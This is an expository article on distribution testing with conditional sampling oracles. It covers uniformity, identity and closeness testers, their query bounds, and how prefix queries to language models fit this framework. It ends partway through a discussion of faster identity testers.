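# Conditional sampling oracles in distribution testing, and what they show about the power of prefix queries

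## Distributions, samples and the difference between testing and copying

Distribution testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many observations an algorithm needs to decide something about an unknown probability distribution. It grew out of property testing, in which an algorithm inspects a very large object in a few places and must say whether the object has some property or is far from having it. In distribution testing, the object is a distribution. Statisticians tested hypotheses long before that, but, as Canonne explains in *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (2020), they mostly study what happens as the number of samples grows past the number of possible outcomes. Computer scientists concentrate on the case where the outcomes vastly outnumber the samples.

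Text from a language model belongs to that opposite case. Much of the recent work studies what an algorithm gains when it can do more than receive samples, for instance when it can choose a subset of the outcomes and sample only from that subset. Judging the gain requires knowing how many samples an algorithm needs without this extra access.

### Distance and testers

A distribution over N outcomes is a list of N non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The weakest access to it is a sampling oracle, which returns one outcome per call, drawn from the distribution independently of earlier calls. The algorithm is not given the probabilities.

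The usual measure of how much two distributions differ is total variation distance. *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) gives two equivalent forms of it, which are half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose P gives three outcomes the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Q gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The differences are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6, so the distance is 0.3. The probability of the first outcome also differs by 0.3, and no event has a larger difference. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also limits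 how well any evaluation can tell the two distributions apart. If a grader scores every outcome between 0 and 1, the average scores under P and Q differ by at most 0.3.

A distribution is ε-far from a property if its total variation distance from every distribution with that property is at least ε. A tester is an algorithm that accepts any distribution with the property and rejects any distribution ε-far from it, each with probability at least 2/3. The 2/3 is arbitrary, since repeating the test a modest number of times and taking the majority answer makes the error as small as desired. If a distribution lacks the property but is closer than ε to it, either answer counts as correct. Without that allowance, no finite number of samples would be enough, because a distribution can miss a property by an amount too small to detect.

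### Four problems, and three kinds of answer

Uniformity testing means deciding whether an unknown distribution gives all N outcomes the same probability or is ε-far from uniform. Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate it with a lottery machine that should pick every ball equally often.

Identity testing replaces the uniform distribution with any other fully specified distribution, and the tester must decide whether the unknown distribution equals it or is ε-far from it. In equivalence testing, which many papers call closeness testing, both distributions are unknown, and the tester must decide whether they are equal or ε-far from each other. *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* (2015) explains the difference in everyday terms. An identity test checks whether data came from a claimed source whose behavior is already known, while a closeness test checks whether the same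 source produced two sets of data.

The remaining problem concerns support size, the number of outcomes with probability above zero. *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* (Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2024) illustrates it with someone who has 10,000 jars and wants one specimen of each species of fish in a lake. Either the lake holds at most 10,000 species, or any 10,000 species leave out at least 0.1% of the fish. The problem is to determine how many fish this person must catch to tell which is true.

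All of these are tests, and a test returns one bit. An estimator returns a number, such as the support size, or the distance between two distributions to within ±ε. A learner returns a distribution within distance ε of the unknown one. Without prior knowledge of the unknown distribution, learning it takes about N/ε² samples.

Testing can be harder than learning, so it isn't always the easiest of the three, even though one might expect to test a distribution by learning it and then inspecting the result. Canonne gives a counterexample. Suppose somebody promises that a distribution is uniform. Learning it then takes no samples, because the learner can just write down the uniform distribution. Checking whether the promise is true does take samples.

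### Why samples alone are expensive

A distribution that is uniform on half of the N outcomes and never produces the other half is far from uniform over all N. Each outcome's probability is off by 1/N, so the differences add up to 1 and the distance from uniform is 1/2. Yet detecting the difference takes a great many samples. Canonne, Ron and Servedio (2015) explain why in a footnote to *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples*.

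Suppose someone chooses the half at random and keeps it secret. As long as no outcome repeats, the tester sees distinct outcomes in random order, with the same probabilities as if the distribution were uniform on all N. Only repeats can help it tell the two cases apart, because they are twice as likely when half the outcomes are missing.

Repeats are rare until the number of draws approaches √N. This is the birthday paradox. Although the year has 365 days, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday, because they make 253 pairs. In general, m draws make about m²/2 pairs, and under the uniform distribution each pair matches with probability 1/N. *Instance-Optimal Uniformity Testing and Tracking* (2025) uses the bound that with at most √N/2 draws from the uniform distribution, the chance of any repeat is at most 1/4. The same bound holds for the half-domain distribution,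 where each pair matches with probability 2/N. A tester has to accept the uniform distribution with probability at least 2/3 and the half-domain distribution with probability at most 1/3, a difference of at least 1/3. Repeats occur at most a quarter of the time, so they cannot produce that difference. No tester can therefore succeed with only √N/2 draws, however much computing time it has.

Counting repeats is also a good way to test. The probability that two draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities. This sum is 1/N for the uniform distribution, its smallest possible value, and at least (1 + 4ε²)/N for any distribution ε-far from uniform. Among m draws, an ε-far distribution therefore produces at least about 2ε²m²/N more matching pairs on average than the uniform distribution. The count under the uniform distribution fluctuates by about m/√N, and the excess exceeds these fluctuations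 once m passes roughly √N/ε².

Turning this sketch into a proof took until 2016, because the fluctuations are harder to control when the distribution is not uniform. Goldreich and Ron proposed the method in 2000 with a guarantee of √N/ε⁴ samples, and Paninski showed in 2008 that no tester can do better than order √N/ε². *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) proved that Goldreich and Ron's method reaches that limit. The constant in the proof is 3,200, so the constants that such formulas leave out can be large.

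Identity testing costs the same as uniformity testing up to a constant factor, because Goldreich found a way to convert any identity problem into a uniformity problem. Equivalence testing costs more. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, settled the price with a simple tester. If an outcome appears X times among the samples from one distribution and Y times among those from the other, it contributes ((X − Y)² − X − Y)/(X + Y) to a running total. The total averages zero when the distributions are equal and grows when they differ. An outcome seen only once contributes exactly zero, so here too everything depends on repeats, but now the tester has no written-down distribution to say how many repeats to expect. The cost is the larger of two terms, N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √N/ε². They cross where ε is about N^(−1/4), and for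 any coarser accuracy the N^(2/3) term is the larger. (Chan and colleagues measure distance without the factor of one half, which changes only constants.)

Support size is harder still. Estimating it is impossible without a further assumption, because any number of outcomes might have so little total probability that none of them appears in the samples. Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, make the usual assumption that every non-zero probability is at least 1/N. Counting the distinct outcomes seen then takes about N·log(1/ε) samples to come within ±εN of the true support size. Their estimator reweights the outcomes that appear only a few times to estimate how many remain unseen. This reduces the number of samples by a factor of about log N, and they prove that no method can reduce it further. Ferreira Pinto and Harms avoid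 the assumption by testing whether the support has at most s outcomes instead of estimating its size. Their algorithm needs about s/(ε log s) samples, times a factor log(1/ε), regardless of the size of the domain.

The table gives the number of samples each task needs for N = 2^40, about 1.1 trillion outcomes. *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (Kamath, 2026) gives all three formulas for the equality tests, and the support-size formula is Wu and Yang's. The numbers omit constants and any logarithmic factors not shown in the formulas. Logarithms are natural.

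| Problem | Samples needed | N = 2^40, ignoring ε | N = 2^40, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | √N/ε² | 1 million | 100 million |
| Identity | √N/ε² | 1 million | 100 million |
| Equivalence | max(N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √N/ε²) | 110 million | 2.3 billion |
| Support size, to within ±εN | (N/log N)·log²(1/ε) | 40 billion | 210 billion |

Estimating distances also takes many samples. Canonne and colleagues list the number needed to estimate how far a distribution is from uniform, for constant ε, as about N/log N. At N = 2^40 that is again about 40 billion samples, while a uniformity test needs about a million (constants dropped in both).

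These sample counts are for the worst case. Canonne describes a result of Valiant and Valiant showing that the number of samples needed for identity testing depends on the known distribution. It is much smaller when most of the probability is on a few outcomes, but not when the probability is spread over very many outcomes.

### Language models and their copiers

A language model fits this framework once the string length n is fixed. The alphabet Σ is the set of possible symbols, which for a real model are tokens (words and fragments of words). For every prefix, or beginning of a string, the model gives a probability for each possible next symbol. The probability of a whole string is the product of these next-symbol probabilities. For example, if n = 2, the first symbol is *a* with probability 0.6, and *b* follows *a* with probability 0.5, then the string *ab* has probability 0.3. Price and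 colleagues treat a language model this way, as a distribution over all strings of length n.

The number of outcomes is then N = |Σ|^n, which grows exponentially with length. Strings of 40 bits already give the 2^40 of the table. Price and colleagues cite the Qwen models, whose alphabet has 151,643 tokens. Two such tokens allow 23 billion strings and three allow about 3.5 × 10^15, so a real model passes the table's N at the third token. At ten tokens N is about 6 × 10^51, and testing uniformity takes about √N, or 8 × 10^25, samples, ignoring constants and ε. The developers of Qwen recommend sampling from only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but this truncation still leaves about ten trillion possible strings of ten tokens.

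For language models, the realistic questions are about identity and equivalence, not uniformity. For example, a customer may want to know whether a cheap provider serves the same model as an expensive one. In the worst case, testing identity or equivalence needs at least as many samples as testing uniformity.

A copier needs a working model, not just the yes-or-no answer that is enough for the customer comparing two providers. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) formalises this aim, which is learning in the terms used above. By querying the original, the copier must produce a description of a distribution within a chosen total variation distance of the original's, together with an efficient way to sample from it. The copier can then generate as much text as it likes without another query. It needs to reproduce only the original's behaviour, not its weights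 or architecture.

Both can use more than samples, because anyone who can have a model continue a piece of text can choose how the string begins. This is called a prefix query. It fixes the first symbols, and the model draws the rest from the distribution restricted to strings that begin that way. In the two-letter model, a query that fixes *a* returns *ab* half the time, even though *ab* has a probability of only 0.3. Liu and Moitra let each query return the whole continuation, so a query with an empty prefix is an ordinary sample. Price and colleagues let each query return one symbol, so a full continuation takes up to n queries, and query counts under the two conventions can differ by that factor.

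## The conditional sampling oracle and how it differs from other kinds of access

A conditional sampling oracle takes a set S of outcomes, which the algorithm chooses, and returns one outcome i from S with probability D(i)/D(S). Here D is the unknown distribution, D(i) is the probability of outcome i, and D(S) is the total probability of S. Each answer is drawn independently of the earlier ones. If S is the whole domain, the answer is an ordinary sample, so the oracle is at least as strong as a sampling oracle. It also lets an algorithm be adaptive, choosing each set based on earlier answers, whereas ordinary sampling gives the algorithm no choice.

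Suppose four outcomes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. Outcomes 3 and 4 have a total probability of 0.1, so a query on the set S = {3, 4} returns 3 with probability 0.08/0.1 = 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2. Conditioning preserves the ratio between the two probabilities, so outcome 3 is still four times as likely as outcome 4. The answers would have the same distribution if the original probabilities were 0.0008 and 0.0002, because the oracle does not report D(S), the total probability of S.

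An algorithm with only ordinary samples could imitate a conditional query by throwing away every draw outside S. On average, it would need 1/D(S) draws for each one it kept, which is ten draws if S has probability 1/10 and a million if S has probability one in a million.

### Where the idea came from

Two groups independently proposed the oracle in 2012. Chakraborty and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2013, and Canonne and colleagues presented it at another in 2014.

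Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a lottery machine that mixes numbered balls in a spinning drum and then releases one. An inspector who always loads all N balls gets one ordinary sample per activation, and needs about √N activations to check that the machine is fair. If the inspector instead loads only some of the balls, each activation gives a conditional sample, and the number of activations needed no longer depends on N.

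The example assumes, as Chakraborty and colleagues state, that each ball's chance of being drawn depends only on its own physical characteristics. If a heavy ball pushes its neighbours around, the balls' relative chances may differ between a half-empty drum and a full one, and the draws then no longer come from D restricted to S. The same problem could arise in the laboratory example of Canonne and colleagues, in which a scientist growing bacteria adds something to the environment so that only cells with certain characteristics survive. Both papers also give the example of polling, in which pollsters divide the population into groups and sample each group separately.

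Another objection is that an arbitrary set can be too large to describe. With N = 2^40 outcomes, specifying an arbitrary set S takes one bit per outcome, or about 137 gigabytes per query. Chakraborty and colleagues reply that many of their algorithms need only simple sets. A set of two outcomes, for example, takes 80 bits.

Researchers have since used conditional queries in practice to check samplers, which are programs that are supposed to draw from a stated distribution. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023) adds queries conditioned on pairs of outcomes to samplers that draw random solutions to a set of constraints. *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (2025) checks samplers by conditioning on intervals of integers.

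### Sets with zero probability

The formula D(i)/D(S) is undefined when D(S) is zero, so the definition needs a rule for that case. Canonne and colleagues have the oracle report failure, which ends the run, while Chakraborty and colleagues have it return a uniformly random element of S.

Reporting failure gives more information than returning a uniform sample. Suppose outcomes 3 and 4 both have probability zero. Under the failure rule, one query on {3, 4} reveals this. Under the uniform rule, the oracle returns each outcome with probability 1/2, as it would if each had probability 0.001, so no number of queries on that set can distinguish the two cases.

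Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel (2022), in *Support Size Estimation*, therefore treat the failure rule as the stronger model. (This is Diptarka Chakraborty, not the Sourav Chakraborty of the 2012 paper.) As an example, they note that the known method for estimating support size from few queries under the uniform rule has to assume that no outcome has a probability far below 1/N. The failure rule removes the need for this assumption.

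Canonne and colleagues call their own failure rule the stricter one because a failure ends the run, so a non-adaptive algorithm that queries any set smaller than the whole domain will fail on some distribution. Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel differ only in letting the algorithm continue after a failure. The algorithm then knows that the set it queried has probability zero, which can only help it.

*Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (Adar, 2025) assumes even less, only that the answer lies in S. This is probably the closest match to a language model that samples only from its most likely tokens, because such a model still returns some continuation when given a prefix it would never produce itself.

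For many results, the choice of rule makes no difference. An algorithm can avoid the problem by querying only sets that contain an outcome it has already seen, as the algorithms of Canonne and colleagues do. To prove that a task is hard, Chakraborty and colleagues replace D with a distribution that draws uniformly from the whole domain with probability 1/N and from D otherwise. This changes the distribution by at most 1/N in total variation distance and gives every outcome positive probability. If a query set had probability zero under D, the new distribution returns a uniform draw from it, as the uniform rule would.

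### Measuring a ratio

Conditional samples preserve the ratios between probabilities, so their basic use is to estimate those ratios. Canonne and colleagues do this with a subroutine called Compare, which takes two disjoint sets X and Y and estimates D(Y)/D(X) to within a factor of 1 ± η. The algorithm that calls Compare also sets K, the largest ratio to measure, and δ, the acceptable probability of error.

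1. Query the union of X and Y about K·log(1/δ)/η² times, and let f be the fraction of answers that lie in Y. On average, f equals D(Y)/(D(X) + D(Y)).
2. If f is below 2/(3(K + 1)), return "Low". If 1 − f is below that threshold, return "High".
3. Otherwise return f/(1 − f).

If the true ratio lies between 1/K and K, Compare returns a number within a factor of 1 ± η of it with probability at least 1 − δ. Outside that range, with the same probability, Compare returns either an equally accurate number or the correct one of the two words.

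The factor K arises because the less likely set may appear in only one of every K + 1 answers. Estimating its frequency to within a relative error of η takes about 1/η² appearances, and so about K/η² queries.

In the four-outcome example, let X be {4} and Y be {3}, so that the true ratio is 4. Of 1,000 queries on {3, 4}, about 800 return outcome 3, give or take 13. The estimated ratio is then typically between 3.7 and 4.3.

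Now suppose that the same two outcomes have probabilities of 8 and 2 in a trillion. Compare still needs only 1,000 queries for the same accuracy. Ordinary sampling would produce one of the two outcomes about once in 100 billion draws, so collecting 1,000 hits would take about 10^14 draws. The oracle is powerful mainly because the number of queries a comparison needs depends on how unequal the probabilities of the two sets are, not on how rare the sets are.

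### From ratios to probabilities

To estimate D(x), the probability of a single outcome x, an algorithm can split the domain in half and measure what share of the probability lies in the half containing x. It then splits that half and measures again, continuing until only x is left. The product of the measured shares is the estimate of D(x). For N = 2^40 there are 40 shares, and each must be measured accurately enough that the combined error stays small.

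Adar, Fischer and Levi (2025), in *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model*, give a method that needs far fewer queries. They compare x with a random set of outcomes, none much more likely than x, whose total probability is close to that of x. They find the right size for this set by binary search over about log N possibilities, which takes about log log N queries for a fixed accuracy. They also prove that no method can improve on this order of growth. At N = 2^40, log log N is only about 5 (with base-2 logarithms and constants dropped), but the constants matter. Adar and colleagues describe the constant in their main algorithm as unrealistic, and they offer a variant that reduces it in exchange for a slightly worse formula for the number of queries.

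No such method can estimate the probability of every outcome. Canonne and colleagues give a distribution in which outcome 1 has probability 1 − φ, for a tiny φ, and all the others share φ equally. To estimate the probability of outcome 2, an algorithm has to estimate φ. Querying a set without outcome 1 doesn't help, because the samples are uniform over that set whatever φ is. If the set includes outcome 1, each query returns it with probability at least 1 − φ, so the algorithm needs about 1/φ queries to see any other outcome. Mass estimators are therefore allowed to fail on a group of outcomes with small total probability.

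### Oracles that reveal probabilities

Other oracles return probabilities directly. The simplest is an evaluation oracle, which takes an outcome x and returns D(x). *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) studies dual access, which combines evaluation with ordinary sampling. It also studies a cumulative version for ordered domains, where a query returns the total probability of all outcomes up to a given position. The table lists these and several related oracles.

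| Access | The algorithm supplies | The oracle returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | nothing | a draw x from D |
| Conditional sampling | a set S | a draw x from D restricted to S |
| Evaluation | an outcome x | D(x) |
| Dual | nothing, or an outcome x | a draw from D, or D(x) |
| Cumulative dual | nothing, or a position j | a draw from D, or D(1) + … + D(j) |
| Probability-revealing sampling | nothing | a draw x from D, and D(x) |
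| Probability-revealing conditional sampling | a set S | a draw x from D restricted to S, and D(x) |
| Conditional evaluation | a set S | a draw x from D restricted to S, D(x), and D(x)/D(S) |

Which kind of access is realistic depends on the object. With a lottery machine, anyone can sample conditionally by leaving balls out, but nobody can read off a ball's probability. With a sorted dataset, probability queries are more realistic, because looking up how often an item occurs takes only about log N steps. Canonne and Rubinfeld also mention Google's published model of five-word sequences in English, which came with both the probabilities and the underlying texts.

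With exact probabilities, some tests need very few queries. If D is ε-far from uniform, the outcomes with probability above 1/N exceed it by at least ε in total, so a random draw lands on one of them with probability at least ε. About 1/ε draws, each followed by a look-up, are enough to detect this. To estimate the distance from uniform, the algorithm computes 1 − 1/(N·D(x)) for each draw x, or zero if D(x) is at most 1/N. The expected value of this quantity is exactly the distance, and about 1/ε² draws estimate it to within ±ε. For ε = 0.1 that is about 100 draws, whatever N is, while ordinary sampling needs about 40 billion at N = 2^40 (constants dropped in both).

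Both algorithms look up only outcomes they have already drawn, so probability-revealing samples are enough for them. Dual access is stronger in general, because it also allows look-ups of outcomes that have never been drawn. *Estimating the Effective Support Size in Constant Query Complexity* (2022) explains why this often helps little. If the labels carry no information, an algorithm can only guess at unseen outcomes, and if the domain is padded with enough outcomes of probability zero, nearly every guess will hit one of them.

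Cumulative access is at least as strong as dual access, since subtracting two neighbouring totals gives D(x). Canonne and Rubinfeld note that this no longer works if the answers are slightly inaccurate, because a 1% error in a total near 0.5 is far larger than a probability of one in a trillion.

### Which kinds of access are comparable

Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel point out that conditional sampling is neither stronger nor weaker than probability-revealing sampling. Two distributions show why, and they also separate conditional sampling from dual access.

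When a distribution is uniform on an unknown set of unknown size, one probability-revealing sample gives the size, because the revealed probability is 1 divided by that size. An algorithm with only conditional samples needs about log log N queries to estimate the size well. Adar and colleagues use distributions of this kind to prove their lower bound.

Now suppose outcome 1 has all but 10^−15 of the probability, and a single unknown outcome has the rest. One conditional query on everything except outcome 1 returns the unknown outcome. With dual access, the algorithm must either look up the probabilities of outcomes one by one, which takes about half a trillion look-ups on average when N = 2^40, or draw about 10^15 samples.

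Even so, Canonne and Rubinfeld find that dual access beats conditional sampling on most standard testing problems. This is consistent with the hidden-outcome example, because finding that outcome doesn't help a tester that ignores any difference smaller than ε.

A model that combines conditioning with revealed probabilities is at least as strong as a model with only one of them. *A Scalable Shannon Entropy Estimator* (Golia, Juba and Meel, 2022) introduced probability-revealing conditional sampling and described it as weaker than separate conditional and evaluation oracles, on the grounds that it does not give D(x) for an arbitrary x. But the paper's definition seems to allow conditioning on a set with one element, and a query on {x} returns x and D(x). If such sets are allowed, the two models have the same power.

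Conditional evaluation goes further, because dividing D(x) by D(x)/D(S) gives the exact probability of any nonempty set. Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel show that equivalence testing then takes two queries, however small ε is, while testing with probability-revealing conditional samples takes about 1/ε queries. Their hard case starts from the uniform distribution, doubles the probability of one random outcome and sets another to zero. An algorithm that gets only individual probabilities must find one of the two altered outcomes. But the total probability of a random half of the domain differs from its uniform value by 1/N whenever that half contains exactly one of them, which happens about half the time. Detecting this difference at N = 2^40 takes about twelve correct decimal places, so the two-query test depends on exact answers in a way that Compare does not.

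## Uniformity and identity testing with a number of queries independent of domain size

A tester that can query two outcomes at a time can test uniformity without relying on repeated samples. In the earlier example, the distribution is uniform on a secret half of the domain, and at N = 2^40 half a million ordinary samples cannot reliably tell it from the uniform distribution. A tester with pair queries can draw one outcome x, pick y at random from the whole domain, and query {x, y} ten times. If y lies in the missing half, all ten answers are x, which has probability 1/1,024 under the uniform distribution. Two choices of y include a missing outcome with probability 3/4, so 21 queries, one to draw x and ten for each y, are enough for any N.

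A distribution can also be far from uniform even if every outcome has positive probability. The tester of Canonne and colleagues works in every case, and it too uses only ordinary samples and samples conditioned on pairs of outcomes.

### Finding a heavy outcome and a light one

Suppose D is ε-far from uniform. Then the outcomes with probability above 1/N exceed 1/N by at least ε in total. Those that exceed it by less than ε/(2N) contribute less than ε/2 of this total, because there are at most N of them. The remaining outcomes, which have probability at least (1 + ε/2)/N, contribute at least ε/2. A draw from D therefore lands on one of these heavy outcomes with probability at least ε/2.

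The outcomes below 1/N fall short of it by at least ε in total as well, and those with probability at most (1 − ε/2)/N account for at least half of that. No outcome can fall short by more than 1/N, so there are at least εN/2 of these light outcomes. An outcome picked uniformly from the domain is therefore light with probability at least ε/2. (Canonne and colleagues use ε/4 where this argument has ε/2, which changes only constants.)

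A simple tester looks for heavy outcomes by sampling from the distribution and for light outcomes by picking uniformly from the domain. It needs both searches because a single outcome might hold all the excess probability, and a uniform pick would almost never find it, while a light outcome might have probability zero and never appear in a sample.

1. Draw a few times 1/ε outcomes from D.
2. Pick equally many outcomes uniformly from the domain, which takes no queries.
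3. Run Compare, the subroutine that estimates the ratio of two probabilities, on every pair with one outcome from each group. Reject if any ratio is clearly different from 1.

A heavy outcome is at least 1 + ε times as likely as a light one, and Compare needs about 1/ε² queries to detect such a ratio. Comparing about 1/ε² pairs therefore takes about 1/ε⁴ queries, or 10,000 for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

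Chakraborty and colleagues use the same two searches but put all the outcomes they find into one set, then run a tester for ordinary samples on D restricted to that set. The set has only about 1/ε outcomes, so the number of queries does not depend on N. However, the outcomes in the set may all be equally likely except for one heavy and one light one, so the restricted distribution may be only about ε² from uniform. Canonne and colleagues estimate that this method also takes roughly 1/ε⁴ queries.

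### Balancing the search against the comparison

The simple tester makes enough draws to find heavy outcomes when they are as rare as possible, and enough queries per comparison to recognise them when their probabilities are as close to 1/N as possible. These two cases cannot occur together, because the total excess must be at least ε. If the heavy outcomes have probability about (1 + γ)/N, with γ ≤ 1, they make up at least about an ε/γ fraction of all draws. Finding one takes about γ/ε draws, and recognising it takes about 1/γ² queries per comparison. The product is 1/(εγ), which is largest when γ is about ε.

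The table shows the cost at each scale for ε = 0.1, with constants and logarithmic factors dropped.

| Relative deviation γ | Outcomes to inspect, γ/ε | Queries per comparison, 1/γ² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1.6 | 12.5 |

Since γ is unknown, the tester runs one round for each scale of γ. The number of queries in a round halves each time γ doubles, so all the rounds together use less than twice as many queries as the largest one.

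This works only if the tester compares each outcome it inspects with a few others, not with a whole second group. Canonne and colleagues therefore first pick a constant number of reference outcomes uniformly from the domain. Either at least half of all outcomes have probability below 1/N, or more than half have probability at least 1/N. In the first case, some reference outcome is very likely to be below 1/N, and a heavy outcome drawn from D is noticeably more probable than that reference. In the second, some reference outcome is very likely to be at 1/N or above, and a light outcome picked from the domain is noticeably less probable. The total number of queries, including logarithmic factors, is proportional to log²(1/ε)/ε².

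### A worked example

Suppose half the outcomes have probability (1 + a)/N and the other half (1 − a)/N, with a = 0.2. The distance from uniform is a/2, or 0.1. A query on one outcome from each half returns the more probable one with probability 1.2/(1.2 + 0.8) = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for each outcome under the uniform distribution.

A tester that doesn't know which outcomes are in which half can try to tell this distribution from uniform by picking two pairs at random and querying each 500 times. It rejects if any outcome makes up at least 55% of its pair's answers. By the Chernoff bound, which limits how likely an average is to be far from its expected value, the probability that a share is off by 0.05 or more in a given direction is at most exp(−2 × 0.05² × 500), or about 0.082.

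- If D is uniform, a false alarm can come from either outcome of either pair, so its probability is at most 4 × 0.082 = 0.33.
- If D is the uneven distribution, both pairs fall within a single half with probability at most 1/4. Otherwise the tester misses the mixed pair with probability at most 0.082. The total probability of error is at most 0.31.

Both error probabilities are below the permitted 1/3, so 1,000 queries are enough, with all constants included. But this count applies to one known kind of deviation, while the general tester has to handle every kind.

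This distribution is especially hard to tell from uniform using ordinary samples, because two draws match with probability 1.04/N, the lowest possible at distance 0.1 from uniform. Ignoring constants, the formula √N/ε² gives about 100 million samples at N = 2^40 and 10^14 at N = 2^80, while the pair tester needs 1,000 queries at both sizes.

### Why about 1/ε² queries are necessary

The uneven distribution with a = 2ε, which is exactly ε-far from uniform, also shows that no tester can do much better. Canonne and colleagues prove this by relating the oracle's answers to coin tosses. A fair coin tossed m times gives m/2 heads, give or take about √m/2. A coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + 4ε gives 4εm more heads on average. This surplus exceeds the typical fluctuation only when m is at least on the order of 1/ε².

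Suppose someone has one of these two coins, without knowing which, and wants to imitate the oracle using one toss per query. For a pair with one outcome from each half, the imitator returns the outcome that is more probable under the uneven distribution with probability 5/8 after heads and 3/8 after tails. That outcome then comes up with probability 1/2 if the coin is fair, as under the uniform distribution, and 1/2 + ε if it is biased, as under the uneven one.

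Other sets need numbers different from 5/8 and 3/8, but Canonne and colleagues show that suitable numbers always exist and depend only on the set. The toss decides which half the answer comes from, and the imitator then picks uniformly among the set's members in that half. If the whole set lies in one half, the answer is uniform in either case and gives no information.

A tester that needed far fewer than 1/ε² queries could therefore tell the two coins apart with far fewer tosses than that task requires. The argument applies to query sets of any size. It also applies to adaptive testers, because the imitator can answer each query as it arrives. So for uniformity testing, larger sets improve on pairs by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

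### Identity testing and very unequal probabilities

In identity testing, the tester compares an unknown distribution with a known distribution D* instead of the uniform distribution. Goldreich's conversion reduces this problem to uniformity testing when the tester has only ordinary samples. Narayanan (2020), in *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model*, explains why the conversion fails for conditional queries.

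The conversion splits each outcome into copies. If D* gives x a probability of k/N, then x gets k copies, and D* becomes uniform over all the copies. To simulate an ordinary sample, the tester draws x from D and picks one of its copies at random. But a uniformity tester also queries pairs of copies, such as one copy of x and one of x′. The only way to simulate this with pairs is to query {x, x′}, pick a random copy of the outcome returned, and discard it if it isn't one of the two copies in the pair. If x has a million copies and x′ has one, it takes about half a million queries to get one usable answer.

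Querying pairs directly on D has the same problem. Suppose D* gives x a probability of 10^−6 and y a probability of 10^−12. A query on {x, y} then returns y about once in a million queries. If D(x) is 50% higher than D*(x), y comes up about once in 1.5 million. Detecting even this large a change takes millions of queries.

Canonne and colleagues' pair-only tester avoids such comparisons. It sorts the outcomes into buckets within which D* varies by at most a factor of two, checks each bucket's total probability with ordinary samples, and compares only pairs of outcomes with nearly equal probabilities under D*. The number of buckets grows with log N, and the tester needs about log⁴N/ε⁴ queries. Ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors, that is 6 billion queries at N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1, against 100 million ordinary samples, so the tester improves on ordinary sampling only in much larger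 domains. Any pair-only tester needs a number of queries that grows with log N.

Chakraborty and colleagues nearly eliminate the dependence on N by using larger sets. They also sort outcomes into buckets, but make the buckets so narrow that D* is nearly uniform within each, so they can run a version of their uniformity tester inside the buckets where samples from D land. They then treat each bucket as a single outcome and repeat the procedure on the resulting domain of roughly log N outcomes. If D is far from D*, the two must differ either within the buckets or in the buckets' total probabilities.

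The number of rounds is about log* N, the number of times the logarithm must be applied to N before the result is at most 1. With base-2 logarithms, log* N is 5 for both N = 2^40 and N = 2^65,536. The number of queries is polynomial in log* N and 1/ε, so in practice the formula hardly depends on N, but the constants do matter. As published, the tester switches to a brute-force method when the domain has at most (400·log(1/ε)·log* N/ε)³ outcomes. For ε = 0.1 this threshold is about 10^14, so the tester would use brute force on a domain of 2^40 outcomes.

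### Comparing one outcome with a set

Canonne and colleagues make the number of queries independent of N by comparing a single outcome with a set of outcomes that has similar total probability under D*. In the example above, x has probability 10^−6. A million outcomes of probability 10^−12 together have the same probability as x, so if D equals D*, a query on x and these million outcomes returns x half the time. If D(x) is 50% too high and the others are unchanged, the query returns x 60% of the time, and a few hundred queries are enough to detect the difference.

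Because D* is given, the tester can build these sets without any queries. It sorts the outcomes from least to most probable under D*. For an outcome j, it divides the outcomes before j into sets that each have between half and twice j's probability under D*. This is possible for all outcomes except those with probability above about ε/10 under D*, which the tester can compare with everything before them at once, and the least probable ones, whose combined probability it checks with ordinary samples. If D* puts nearly all its probability on about 10/ε outcomes or fewer, the tester doesn't need the sets and instead estimates each outcome's probability from ordinary samples.

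If D is ε-far from D*, about 1/ε draws from D are likely to include an outcome j with D(j) at least (1 + ε/2)D*(j). If many of the sets have the wrong probability ratio to j, Compare detects it. If nearly all the sets instead exceed their probability under D* by about the same factor as j, every ratio looks right. But then j and everything before it have too much total probability, which ordinary samples reveal.

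The tester examines about 1/ε outcomes, compares each with about 1/ε randomly chosen sets, and uses about 1/ε² queries for each comparison, for a total of about 1/ε⁴ queries. As with the simple uniformity tester, the total is this high because the tester does a long search and makes every comparison in it precise.

### Reducing 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε²

Falahatgar, Jafarpour and colleagues removed this double overhead in *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling*. Their tester looks for a distinguishing element (an outcome i that is less likely under D than under D*) and a distinguishing set (one whose probability has not fallen in the same proportion).

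The tester finds the element by drawing from D*, which takes no queries because D* is given explicitly. Picking uniformly from the domain would not work, because D might differ from D* only by moving probability ε from outcome 1 to outcome 2, and a uniform pick would find outcome 1 with probability 1/N. A draw from D* finds outcome 1 with probability at least ε.

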